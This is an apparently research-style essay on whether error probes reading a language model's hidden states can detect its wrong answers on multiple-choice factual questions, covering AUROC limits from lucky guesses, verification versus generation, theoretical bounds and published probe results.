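# Does a language model hold the knowledge needed to check its own answers? Error prediction on multiple-choice factual questions

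## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A language model is a program that, given some text, computes a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Such models answer many factual questions correctly and get others wrong in the same fluent tone. Some researchers try to detect these errors with a probe, a small classifier whose input is the numbers the model computes internally while it answers. Probes can often predict that an answer is wrong, but they do less well on some multiple-choice tests of factual knowledge. One proposed reason is that the model lacks the fact it would need to check its answer, or cannot retrieve it.

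*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses this question as an example: which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club? The answer is Oasis. Suppose a model is given four options, (A) The Smiths, (B) Oasis, (C) The Stone Roses and (D) Blur, and picks C. Someone reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes while answering, could notice the mistake if a link between Oasis and the club was active at that moment. A sign that the model had no good grounds for choosing C might also help, although it would not point to Oasis.

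The question matters because developers would like to use probes as monitors, programs that run beside a model and flag answers that look unreliable. A monitor that reads activations cannot detect a fact the model does not represent. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model whose training data never mentioned the city of Bissau. A statement about the city is still true or false, but it is outside what the model has learned. Improving the probe will not recover the missing fact, so the user needs a search engine or a model that has learned it. If the model does represent the fact, a different question or a better probe might be enough.

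### How a model picks an option letter

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of usually thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, partly by mixing in information from earlier positions. The vector for one token after one layer is called a hidden state. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) uses the notation h(l,t) for the hidden state at layer l and token t. Hidden states change with the input, but the weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine what each layer does, stay the same from one question to the next. A fact can therefore be stored in the weights without appearing in the hidden states for a particular question.

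After the last layer the model compares the hidden state at the final position with one vector for each token in its vocabulary, and each comparison yields a score, or logit. To score a multiple-choice question, researchers often look only at the logits of the option letters and turn them into probabilities with the softmax function. For option C this gives

P(C) = exp(z_C) / [exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_D)],

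where z_C is the logit of the letter C. The letter with the highest probability counts as the model's answer, and it is an error if it differs from the letter in the answer key. The letter is only a label, however. The model has to favour one band over the others and then produce the letter that stands beside it, and *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) treats these as two stages.

When a question has two options, the model's choice depends on one number. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) writes it as m = u·h, where h is the final hidden state and u is the difference between the vectors of the two answer tokens. The model gives one answer if m is positive and the other if it is negative. Nothing else in the hidden state affects the choice, so reading the hidden state can reveal more about the truth than reading the answer. It can never reveal less, because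 the answer is a function of the hidden state. The paper separates what a model "knows", meaning what a linear classifier can predict from a hidden state, from what it "expresses", meaning what such a classifier can predict from the model's answer or the probabilities it gives to its answers.

### Probes and the AUROC

A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a coefficient, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. In symbols, p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Training the probe adjusts only w and b, not the language model.

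An error probe predicts whether the model's own answer is wrong. To train one, Orgad and colleagues put questions to a model, compare each response with the reference answer, and store the hidden state with a label of right or wrong. They fit a classifier to these records and use separate validation questions to choose the layer that works best. The classifier then has to be tested on questions outside the training set, because with thousands of coefficients it can fit chance patterns in its training examples. The record for the Boardwalk question would contain the hidden state and the label "wrong", but not Oasis.

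Researchers also have to choose which token's hidden state to read. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) read it at the answer letter when the task is multiple choice, so the model has already answered. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read it after the question and before the first token of the answer.

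An answer probe instead predicts the correct option, whatever the model chose. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) train one, which they call a "knowledge probe", in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*. It has one output per option, and its label for the Boardwalk question would be B. *LUMOS* (2026) pairs each question with one right and one wrong answer, trains a separate classifier at every layer to tell them apart, and keeps the layer that does best on a development set. A reliable answer probe also detects errors, because it predicts B when the model has picked C. A reliable error probe can show that C is wrong, but that still leaves three bands to choose from.

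The usual measure of an error probe is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe gives a random wrong answer a higher risk score than a random right one. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) uses the same pairwise interpretation. Suppose two wrong answers get risk scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three right answers get 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The score of 0.8 is higher than all three right answers' scores, and 0.4 is higher than two of them, so the probe orders five of the six pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe orders most pairs incorrectly. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, halving every score would leave it at 0.83, and it does not show how many false alarms to expect at a given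 threshold.

Li and colleagues warn that a high prediction score does not establish what role a representation plays inside the model. A low score is also ambiguous, because the information may be missing from the hidden state or present in a form that a linear classifier cannot read (*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2026).

### The hypothesis

The claim is that error probes do poorly on factual multiple-choice questions because the model lacks the knowledge needed for verification or cannot access it. Verification means using relevant knowledge to judge whether a given answer is correct. In the example, the relevant knowledge is that Oasis, not The Stone Roses, first played at the Boardwalk. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) draws a closely related conclusion, that models can detect their own false statements if their parameters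 contain sufficient knowledge, but it concerns verdicts that models give in words, not predictions made by probes.

The claim is that error probes do poorly because the model lacks the relevant facts. Measuring AUROC on enough tests can settle whether the probes do poorly, but not why. Testing the explanation requires separate evidence about which facts the model has. If the explanation is right, error probes should do better on questions where the model has the relevant fact than on otherwise similar questions where it doesn't. If they stay weak even where the model plainly has the fact, something else is limiting them.

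Missing knowledge does not by itself make errors unpredictable, because a probe can also use a confidence signal, a sign of how sure the model is. If a model spread its probability evenly over the four bands whenever it lacked the fact, and put nearly all of it on one band whenever it had the fact, a probe that read only this spread would rank errors very well without verifying anything. So the hypothesis also requires that missing knowledge barely affect the model's confidence, so that the model settles on C much as it settles on answers for which it has good grounds.

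Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, make a similar distinction using terms from neuroscience. In a first-order system, the same signal determines both the answer and the confidence in it. Under greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most probable token, that signal may be weaker on some questions than on others, but it always favours the chosen answer. A second-order system evaluates the finished answer partly independently, so it can judge that answer wrong. Kumaran and colleagues compare this with human memory, where someone who fails to recall a name may still recognise that a suggested one is wrong.

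Multiple choice makes the comparison awkward. Calderon and colleagues treat multiple-choice questions as tests of recognition, since the correct answer is already on the page. A model that picks C had Oasis among its options and did not choose it, so checking the answer would probably draw on much the same knowledge as choosing it did. On an open question, a check has more room to succeed where recall failed. How much more is unsettled. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a dispute over whether models verify facts any better than they generate them.

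### Three conditions behind a wrong answer

Researchers call knowledge absent when no test of the model recovers the fact, and they infer that the weights do not store it. Calderon and colleagues call this an encoding failure. They count a fact as encoded if the model reproduces it in more than half of its gradable responses to at least one prompt that restores the original surrounding text. Because absence is always inferred from failed attempts, a better prompt might overturn the conclusion. The model may also have learned something false in place of the fact. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) distinguishes this "wrong knowledge" from a "knowledge deficit", and does not treat a repeated error alone as evidence that the model has learned a falsehood.

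Inaccessible knowledge is in the weights, but the model does not retrieve it when given the question as worded. In the Boardwalk example, a model may be able to state that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk and still fail when the question starts from the club and asks for the band. Calderon and colleagues set a stricter standard for knowing a fact than for encoding it. To know a fact, the model must correctly answer every question in a set about it, with different phrasings and in both directions.

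Knowledge is unused when it can be read from the hidden state for the question being asked, but the model still answers incorrectly. For example, the hidden state identifies Oasis as the answer, but something else, perhaps a bias towards the letter C, determines the output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) calls this "present but not used".

The conditions lead to different expectations for four kinds of test.

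| Condition | Error probe | Answer probe | Repeated sampling | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Has only a confidence signal to go on; near 0.5 if the model is equally sure of right and wrong answers | No better than luck | Scattered letters, or the same wrong letter each time | Answers may change but do not settle on the correct option |
| Inaccessible | As for absent knowledge, on the original wording | No better than luck on the original wording | Mostly wrong on the original wording | Some wordings bring out the correct answer |
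| Unused | Can do well, if the conflict leaves a readable trace | Finds the correct option although the model does not choose it | The correct letter may turn up, unless the competing pull is strong | A change of format may release the correct answer |

Tests that use a question's original wording cannot distinguish absent from inaccessible knowledge, so separating them requires changing the question. Rewording cannot separate inaccessible from unused knowledge, because it may help with both. For instance, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asks separately for the facts that decide a question. Correct replies rule out ignorance of those facts, but do not show whether the facts were readable in the hidden state when the model made its mistake. Testing that requires an answer probe on the original question.

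Repeated sampling, which means drawing several answers at random according to the model's probabilities, is weaker evidence of knowledge on multiple-choice questions than it may seem. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) groups together wrong answers for which at least one of five further samples is correct, and cautions that this label shows whether sampling can reach a correct answer, not whether the model knows the fact. The caution matters more when there are only four options, because a model that guessed evenly among them would pick the correct letter at least once in five draws about 76% of the time (1 − (3/4)^5).

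The entry for error probes under unused knowledge is also conditional. A hidden state might carry one signal for "B is correct" and another for "the output will be C". A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, which generally can't determine whether the two signals match. The probe may therefore miss an error even where an answer probe finds Oasis, unless the model also encodes the conflict or the conflict lowers its confidence.

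### Rival explanations

A low AUROC on multiple-choice questions could also have other causes. A model with no relevant knowledge still guesses correctly one time in four if it finds the four options equally likely. *FAITH* (2026) classes these answers as "unknown but answered correctly". They are labeled "right" even though they resemble errors internally. The answer key may also be wrong, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) confirmed for two questions in a high-school statistics exam, and the probe then learns from false labels. The multiple-choice format can itself cause errors if the model prefers certain letters or relies on superficial cues in the options. Park and colleagues list both among earlier explanations. The probe may have had too few training examples, which is the reason *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) offers for a mediocre result on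 MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Finally, a model may process some wrong answers just as it processes right ones, which would leave the probe no difference to learn. Lu notes this possibility from earlier work on factual recall.

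## Theory: what it takes to tell that an answer is wrong

When an error probe gives a high risk score to the wrong answer "The Stone Roses", the score may rest on verification or only on a confidence signal. A thought experiment to separate the two is to keep the question the same, force the model to give the correct answer, B (Oasis), instead of C, and read the score again. A verifier computes a score s(q, a) from the question and the answer together, so the risk should fall. A pure guessing signal computes s(q) from the question alone, so it would give all four bands the same risk. The AUROC does not distinguish them because it only compares answers to different questions.

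### From judging options to answering

If a verifier gives the correct option a higher score than every wrong one, it can answer the question by scoring all four bands and choosing the one with the highest score. A model that can fully verify the options therefore has full knowledge of the answer, even if it ordinarily outputs C. Some researchers define knowledge by such a ranking.

Less reliable verification gives less reliable answers, and the mistakes accumulate over the options. For example, a verifier might accept the correct option 90% of the time and reject each wrong option 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. If it picked at random among the options it accepted, or among all four if it accepted none, it would answer about 79% of questions correctly. The main problem is that it would accept at least one of the three wrong options on 27% of questions.

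An error probe's task is easier because it only has to classify the option the model chose as right or wrong. The fewer options remain, the more its output reveals about the correct answer.

With two options, rejecting one means choosing the other. Suppose a model answers 1,000 two-option questions and gets 700 right. A probe flags 200 of the answers, of which 140 are wrong and 60 are right. Switching every flagged answer to the other option gains 140 correct answers and loses 60, so the probe can be used to answer the questions more accurately than the model did, with 780 right instead of 700.

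If the model guesses blindly between two options, half of its guesses are wrong, and swapping them gains as much as it loses. A signal that only detects guessing therefore can't improve accuracy by swapping answers. When 70% of the flagged answers are wrong, the probe must have information about which option is correct, though not necessarily the fact in question. Because it was trained on right and wrong labels, it may have learned that the model says "true" too readily on some topic, and swapping would then correct that bias without any recall of the fact.

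The same flags are less useful with four options. Replacing each of the 200 flagged answers with one of the other three options at random corrects about 47 of the 140 wrong answers but loses all 60 right ones, so the score drops from 700 to about 687. For k options, random replacement raises the score only if more than (k − 1)/k of the flagged answers are wrong, which is 75% for four options. Blind guesses are wrong exactly that often, so a signal that perfectly identifies guesses again gains nothing. Withholding the 200 flagged answers leaves 640 right out of 800, an accuracy of 80%, but this only makes the model more selective without adding to its knowledge.

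### Lucky guesses limit the AUROC

Multiple choice also limits how well a detector can score, even if it identifies exactly where the model is guessing. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 four-option questions. It has learned the facts behind 500 of them and gets 95% of those right. It guesses on the other 500 and gets 25% right. The detector identifies without error which half each question belongs to, but has no other information.

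The known half contains 475 right answers and 25 wrong ones, and the guessed half contains 125 right and 375 wrong. The detector gives every answer in the guessed half a high risk score, which covers 375 of the 400 wrong answers, or 93.75%. It gives a low score to 475 of the 600 right answers, or 79.2%. Tied pairs count as half in the AUROC, so for a detector with only two scores it equals the average of these percentages:

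(0.9375 + 0.7917) / 2 ≈ 0.865.

Suppose the model must instead name the band without being given options, and a guess never succeeds. All 475 right answers come from the known half and get a low score, while 500 of the 525 wrong answers get a high one. The AUROC is (0.952 + 1) / 2 ≈ 0.976. The model has the same knowledge as before, and the detector works equally well. The AUROC is lower on multiple choice because the 125 lucky guesses count as "right" even though the detector correctly flagged them as guesses.

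| Format | Chance that a guess is right | Model's accuracy | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 50% | 72.5% | 0.782 |
| Four options | 25% | 60% | 0.865 |
| Ten options | 10% | 52.5% | 0.926 |
| Open answer | 0% | 47.5% | 0.976 |

Verification helps only in the known half. If the detector also caught the 25 slips there and ranked them as the riskiest answers, its AUROC on four options would rise to about 0.902. That is the maximum, because the model knows nothing that would distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones. In open answering, the same detector would reach an AUROC of 1.

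The AUROC limit is lower for models that know less. If the model knew only a fifth of the four-option questions, the detector that separates known from unknown questions would score about 0.735, against 0.994 in open answering. In this example, missing knowledge lowers the AUROC by producing lucky guesses. The hypothesis from the first section also requires that the model look equally sure whether or not it has the fact. Comparing a multiple-choice test with an open test cannot separate these two effects unless the comparison accounts for lucky guesses.

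Standard scoring also encourages models to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider tests that award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". On these tests, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Most of the popular tests they reviewed score this way, so tuning a model for high scores favors answering even when the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

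Few questions are purely "known" or "guessed", because partial knowledge can eliminate options. A model may know that the Boardwalk was in Manchester and that Blur came from London, and so rule out D without knowing which of the remaining bands is correct. If partial knowledge removed two wrong options from every question in the guessed half, the model would get 50% of that half right. Its overall accuracy would rise from 60% to 72.5%, but its errors would be harder to tell from its correct answers, and the detector's AUROC would fall from 0.865 to 0.782.

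Partial knowledge is also enough to verify some answers. Had the model chosen Blur, it could have detected the mistake from the facts about Manchester and London. But the model can also use those facts when it chooses, so most of the errors it actually makes will be ones that its partial knowledge does not rule out. Wrong options are harder to reject when they are more plausible. *The Future of Facts* gives the example that London is harder to reject than "Banana" as the capital of France. It also reports a test on the weekly Billboard Hot 100 chart, in which models rejected a wrong song for a given rank and week less often when the song had held that rank in a neighbouring week than when it was drawn at random from the top ten.

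### Checking a solution and checking a fact

Some tasks are much easier to check than to solve. To check a completed 4 × 4 Sudoku, one looks for repeated numbers in each row, column and quadrant. This requires knowing only the rules, while finding the solution requires a search. Much of mathematics is similar, since one can check a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation.

There is no such procedure for checking an isolated fact. Nothing in the words "Oasis" and "Boardwalk" shows that they belong together, so a checker must have learned the link, or some other fact that implies it or rules it out. Checking may still have a smaller advantage over answering. *The Future of Facts* points out that a verdict requires choosing between a few tokens, such as "true" and "false", whereas producing a name requires choosing every token correctly from the full vocabulary. A weak association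 might therefore be enough to judge a name but not to produce it.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can improve on their own answers by checking them. A model generated 128 answers to each question and then scored each one. The researchers kept the high-scoring answers and measured how much more accurate they were than the full set, a difference they called the generation-verification gap. The gap is positive only if the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones on the same question.

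They expected checking to help little on factual questions, because they thought a correct answer depends on whether the model has learned the fact, and checking the answer would require the same fact. The results for two Qwen-2 models fit this expectation. In the "label" method, the model scored an answer by the probability it gave to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect", and in the "reasoning" method it wrote out a justification first.

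| Task | Method of checking | 7B model: accuracy, gap | 72B model: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Label | 29.1%, +0.8 points | 41.5%, +0.3 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Label | 76.4%, +4.7 points | 81.7%, +2.4 points |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | Reasoning | 2.1%, −0.1 points | 8.8%, +17.0 points |

On Natural Questions, the gap ranged from −2.3 to +0.8 points across all the models tested. On GSM8K, checking with a yes-or-no verdict after written reasoning helped every model except the smallest, by up to 4.1 points. On Sudoku, only a few of the largest models gained substantially, even though the check is easy in principle. The ordering by task therefore roughly matches the theory, but a model also needs the skill to carry out the check.

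The null result on facts is weaker evidence than it looks, because Song and colleagues tested facts only with the label method, which was erratic on GSM8K. There, with the table's cut-off, the label method lowered the accuracy of a 14B Qwen-1.5 model by 5.6 points, while a verdict given after written reasoning raised it by 1.8 points. The models also date from 2023 and 2024.

*The Future of Facts* disputes this conclusion with experiments on invented facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre wrote 150 of them, such as that the substance Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on paraphrases of these facts and, during training, asked the models either to produce a fact or to judge whether a statement about it was true. The models consistently learned to verify the facts before they learned to produce them. For a while, a model could judge the statements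 well above chance but produce almost none of the answers. The gap usually closed with more training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly.

These checks may have been easier than those on a real test. The models had to reject control questions that paired the invented cure with a real disease such as malaria, and a model could do that from what it had learned about malaria. But the pattern also appeared with real facts in large commercial models. When asked for basketball scores from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the correct score 50% of the time, but it accepted a proposed correct score 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time.

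Davidson and colleagues explain the null result on Natural Questions by convergence, meaning that a model can both produce and verify facts that appear often enough in training. This can only be part of the explanation, since the models in the earlier study answered between 6% and 46% of the questions correctly. On many of the other questions, they may have been unable to produce or verify the answer, which would also leave no gap between the two abilities. The studies also measured different things. It is easier for a model to accept a correct score that someone else proposes than to pick out the one correct answer among 128 of its own, where the wrong answers are necessarily ones it finds plausible.

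This dispute matters less for multiple-choice tests. Suppose GPT 5.4 had to choose between the correct basketball score and an altered one by judging each separately. If its verdicts were independent, it would accept only the correct score 70% of the time and only the altered one 2.4% of the time. If it guessed at random in the remaining cases, it would be right about 84% of the time, compared with 50% on the open question. Choosing between options already uses the model's ability to recognise the answer, so a later check can add less.

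Verification also cannot help a model choose between two answers if the model accepts both as correct. Davidson and colleagues changed some of the invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models began to produce the new answers but still accepted the old ones as correct too. If a question offered both answers as options, a verifier like this would accept either choice and detect no error.

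### How checkers fail on different kinds of question

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's solutions to 2,347 mathematics problems, 901 verbal reasoning problems, and 1,196 questions from MMLU-Pro, a college-level multiple-choice exam. The checking model saw the problem and the full written solution, wrote an assessment, and then judged the solution correct or incorrect.

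In all three areas, the checkers accepted correct solutions more reliably on easier problems, but their ability to reject wrong solutions did not vary consistently with difficulty. Case studies suggested that this was because checkers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so they rejected correct solutions when their own was wrong. On hard problems, the checker's own working contained a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct solution. A checker that works this way needs much the same knowledge to verify an answer as to produce one, even in mathematics.

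How often a checker rejected wrong solutions depended on which model had written them. One 72B model rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from a weak 8B model, but only 17% of those from a much stronger 32B model. The weak model's wrong solutions contained contradictions and slips that a checker could spot without knowing the answer, whereas the stronger model's were usually coherent. The same trend held on MMLU-Pro. A bare option letter gives a checker even less to work with than a coherent solution, because it includes no reasoning to check for contradictions.

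Models that were better at solving problems were usually better at checking answers, but the relation depended on difficulty. Zhou and colleagues measured checking accuracy as the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected, so random verdicts would score 50%. On problems of medium difficulty, accuracy rose almost linearly with the checker's problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics it levelled off at around 65%, and on hard knowledge questions it stayed flat regardless of the checker's ability.

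That line would be flat if none of the checkers had the relevant facts, but it could also be flat for another reason. The hard questions were those that the models answered correctly only 10% to 30% of the time. On a multiple-choice exam, some of those correct answers are probably lucky guesses with faulty reasoning, and a careful checker that rejected them would be marked wrong. MMLU-Pro also includes science questions, which often require calculation as well as recall, so its results don't measure fact-checking alone.

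### A bound that links judging to generating

Kalai and colleagues prove a general relation between the errors a model generates and the errors it makes in judging validity. They divide all plausible strings into a set V of valid strings and a set E of errors. The training text has a probability distribution p, and the model has a distribution p̂ after its initial training. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E.

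Now use the same model as a judge. Half of the test cases come from the training distribution and are valid, and the other half are errors drawn uniformly from E. The judge accepts a string if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and rejects it otherwise. Call the share of wrong verdicts err_iiv, for "Is-It-Valid". The result is

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

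where δ is the difference between the probabilities that p and p̂ give to the set of accepted strings.

Twice err_iiv equals the training probability of the valid strings that the judge rejects, plus the fraction of errors that it accepts. Each accepted error has a model probability above 1/|E|, so that fraction is at most the probability that the model generates one of them. The training probability of the rejected valid strings differs by at most δ from the model's total probability for strings below the threshold. Those strings are the remaining errors and some valid strings, and the valid ones have a combined model probability of at most |V|/|E|. Adding these inequalities gives the bound, 2 · err_iiv ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ.

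The term |V|/|E| is small for a birthday, where each correct date faces 364 wrong ones. It is large for a question with four options, where a single correct option faces only three wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues therefore prove a separate bound for pure multiple choice, with exactly one correct answer and at least C options:

err ≥ 2 · (1 − 1/C) · opt.

Here opt is the lowest rate of wrong verdicts that any model in a given family can reach, at any threshold. We can check the formula against blind guessing. If no model in the family can judge better than a coin toss, opt is 0.5, and with four options the error rate must be at least 0.75, which is exactly the error rate of blind guessing.

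The assumptions limit what this implies for error probes. The theory assumes that the training text has no errors and that the wrong answers in the judging task are random. A probe must detect wrong answers that the model itself rates as most likely, and these are probably harder to spot. The judge in the theorem uses only the model's probabilities, so the bound does not cover a classifier that reads hidden states. The bound implies that the model must make errors if validity is hard to judge, but a model that makes many errors may still judge well. Because opt is the best value in a family of models, any particular member can do badly even when opt is low.

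The reduction also gives a reason to expect models to lack some knowledge. Arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern from which a model could infer the ones it has not learned. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already derived a lower bound on false statements about such facts, which the newer theorem recovers. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

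The quantity δ, which bears on the confidence signal, measures a weak form of miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the fit. They include OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on questions with options A to D. The model's probabilities matched how often it was right quite closely before reinforcement learning, and less closely afterwards. Good calibration makes it less likely that a model is equally sure of what it knows and what it guesses, but does not rule this out. A model that is right 60% of the time and puts 60% on every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence has an AUROC of 0.5.

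### Information that a limited reader can use

Whether a hidden state "contains" the correct answer depends on the resources of whoever reads it. Each question has one correct answer, so a reader with unlimited resources could identify the question from the hidden state and look up its answer in a table of every possible question. This would work even if the model knew nothing about the subject. In the sense of classical information theory, nearly every hidden state is therefore fully informative about the correct answer, so this kind of information can't show what a model knows.

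*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) addresses this kind of problem by restricting the reader. Its example is an encrypted message that contains an opponent's plans. Classical theory assigns the message high information about the plans, but someone who cannot break the code learns nothing from it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) states the definition compactly. Choose a family 𝒱 of permitted predictors, for example all linear probes. The usable information that X provides about Y is

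I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y | X).

H_𝒱(Y) is the uncertainty about Y of the best predictor in the family when it does not see X, and H_𝒱(Y | X) is its uncertainty when it does. Both are averages of −log₂ of the probability the predictor gives to the true outcome, so the result is in bits. If the family includes every possible function, the definition reduces to Shannon's classical measure.

The detector from the lucky-guess example can serve as the input. On four-option questions, the uncertainty about whether an answer is wrong is 0.97 bits, and knowing which half a question is in reduces it by 0.42 bits. With open answers, the uncertainty is almost exactly 1 bit, and the same knowledge reduces it by 0.86 bits.

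The model's weights and the question determine every hidden state, so a hidden state cannot hold more information about the correct answer than those inputs do, though it can hold more usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the general point that transforming an input creates no new information but may make existing information easier to use. A linear probe cannot look up a fact in billions of weights, but it can read the fact from a hidden state if the model's layers have retrieved it and written it there in a simple form.

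Conversely, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation may have high total information about something but little usable information, if the encoding is highly nonlinear. An example is the pair of signals from the first section, which a linear probe cannot compare. For a two-option question, let one signal be +1 or −1 depending on which option is correct, and the other +1 or −1 depending on which option the model will choose. The answer is wrong when the signs differ. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear probe does no better than always predicting a 50% risk of error, so it extracts 0 bits, while a probe that can multiply the two signals extracts the full 1 bit.

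A conditional version of the measure quantifies what a reader can extract from one source beyond what another already provides. This suits the comparison between probes and confidence, because it can show how much a hidden state reveals about an error to a reader who already has the probabilities of the four option letters. A positive result means that the hidden state holds useful information that the output probabilities do not. That information might be knowledge of the correct option, or only a better sign that the model was guessing.

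Usable information can also be calculated for a single answer, and it can be negative. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are wrong, and a probe that reads the hidden state gives one wrong answer only a 10% chance of being wrong. The hidden state then contributes log₂(0.1/0.4), or −2 bits, and the probe would have done better using only the overall error rate. A model would produce cases like this if it wrongly chose The Stone Roses with every internal sign of a well-founded answer.

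## Error probes measured on multiple-choice and open questions

The hypothesis is meant to explain why error probes do poorly on multiple-choice questions. Li and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on an open task and a multiple-choice task, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The AUROC for Qwen was 0.944 on the open task and 0.829 on multiple choice, and for Llama it was 0.915 and 0.792. The multiple-choice scores are about 0.12 lower but still well above chance, and the two tasks differ in more than their format.

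### One pair of models on two tasks

Both tasks are about cybersecurity. In the open task, the model reads the name and description of an attack technique or a software weakness and gives its code from MITRE ATT&CK or CWE, two public catalogues. The multiple-choice questions come from the CyberMetric dataset and have four options each.

The tasks define an error differently. On CyberMetric, an answer is wrong if it differs from the answer key. In the open task, it is wrong only if it contains a code that does not exist in the catalogues. If a model is asked for the code for cross-site scripting, which is CWE-79, and gives CWE-89, the code for SQL injection, Li and colleagues would count the answer as right because CWE-89 is a real code. The open probe therefore detects invented codes, while the multiple-choice probe has to detect wrong choices among real alternatives.

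Errors were also rarer in the open task. Qwen erred in 8.0% of 8,664 open responses and on 18.2% of 1,750 multiple-choice questions. Llama's error rates were 3.8% and 18.8%, respectively.

Li and colleagues read the hidden states about 70% of the way through the layers, at the answer letter for multiple choice and averaged over the tokens of the codes for the open task. Orgad and colleagues had recommended reading at the tokens that carry the answer. *To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025) compared the answer tokens with the last token of the prompt on tasks with two to four fixed labels, and found the answer tokens at least as good for most of the model families tested. The choice of position therefore does not obviously explain the lower score on CyberMetric.

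The gap is more likely because the open task was easy to predict. Each prompt had six responses, and the same codes came up under many prompts, so a classifier could learn which codes were fake during training and recognise them in the test. For Qwen, a classifier that saw the codes but not the hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.983, higher than the probe's 0.944.

Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping each code entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, but could not because shared prompts and codes linked 99.2% of the responses into one group. They instead divided the codes into five blocks and tested on one block at a time, counting errors and reading hidden states only for the codes in that block. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.944 to 0.832, almost the same as Qwen's 0.829 on multiple choice.

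This match is partly a coincidence, since the block test used 6,085 responses and changed what counted as an error. Still, it suggests that much of the open task's advantage came from repeated codes rather than the absence of options. Li and colleagues also planned to compare the two tasks formally, but they reported that the comparison was invalid because their program used the wrong set of predictions.

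### What hidden states add to confidence

The study mainly aimed to measure how much hidden states add to what an observer can learn from a model's inputs and outputs. Li and colleagues built a baseline from five sources: the answer itself, surface features such as length, the text of the answer, the prompt, and confidence measures. For multiple choice, the confidence measures included the probabilities of the four letters and the agreement among repeated samples. They trained one classifier on each source and another to combine the five scores. Then they added a sixth score, from the hidden states, and measured how much the AUROC rose.

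| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 (0.001 to 0.003) |
| Llama, open | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 (0.001 to 0.008) |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 (0.019 to 0.039) |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 (0.045 to 0.075) |

Errors were harder to predict on multiple choice, but hidden states improved prediction more there, partly because the baseline left more room for improvement. Qwen's baseline was 0.011 short of a perfect score on the open task and 0.180 short on multiple choice. Hidden states closed about 14% of the gap on the open task and about 16% on multiple choice, so relative to the room for improvement, they helped Qwen's error detector about equally on both tasks.

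For Llama, the shares were 14% and 24%. But Llama usually explained its choices, with a median response of 886 characters, compared with one character for Qwen. The original baseline included only the text of the option Llama chose. When Li and colleagues added the full response, the baseline rose to 0.769 and the gain from hidden states shrank to 0.039, or 17% of the remaining distance.

On multiple-choice questions, nearly all of the baseline's predictive power came from confidence. For Qwen, the answer letter alone gave an AUROC of 0.488, the surface features 0.533, the text of the chosen option 0.530, and the question with all its options 0.578. The confidence measures alone reached 0.826, almost the same as the 0.829 from hidden states. Without the confidence measures, the baseline fell to 0.568, but adding hidden states raised it to 0.825.

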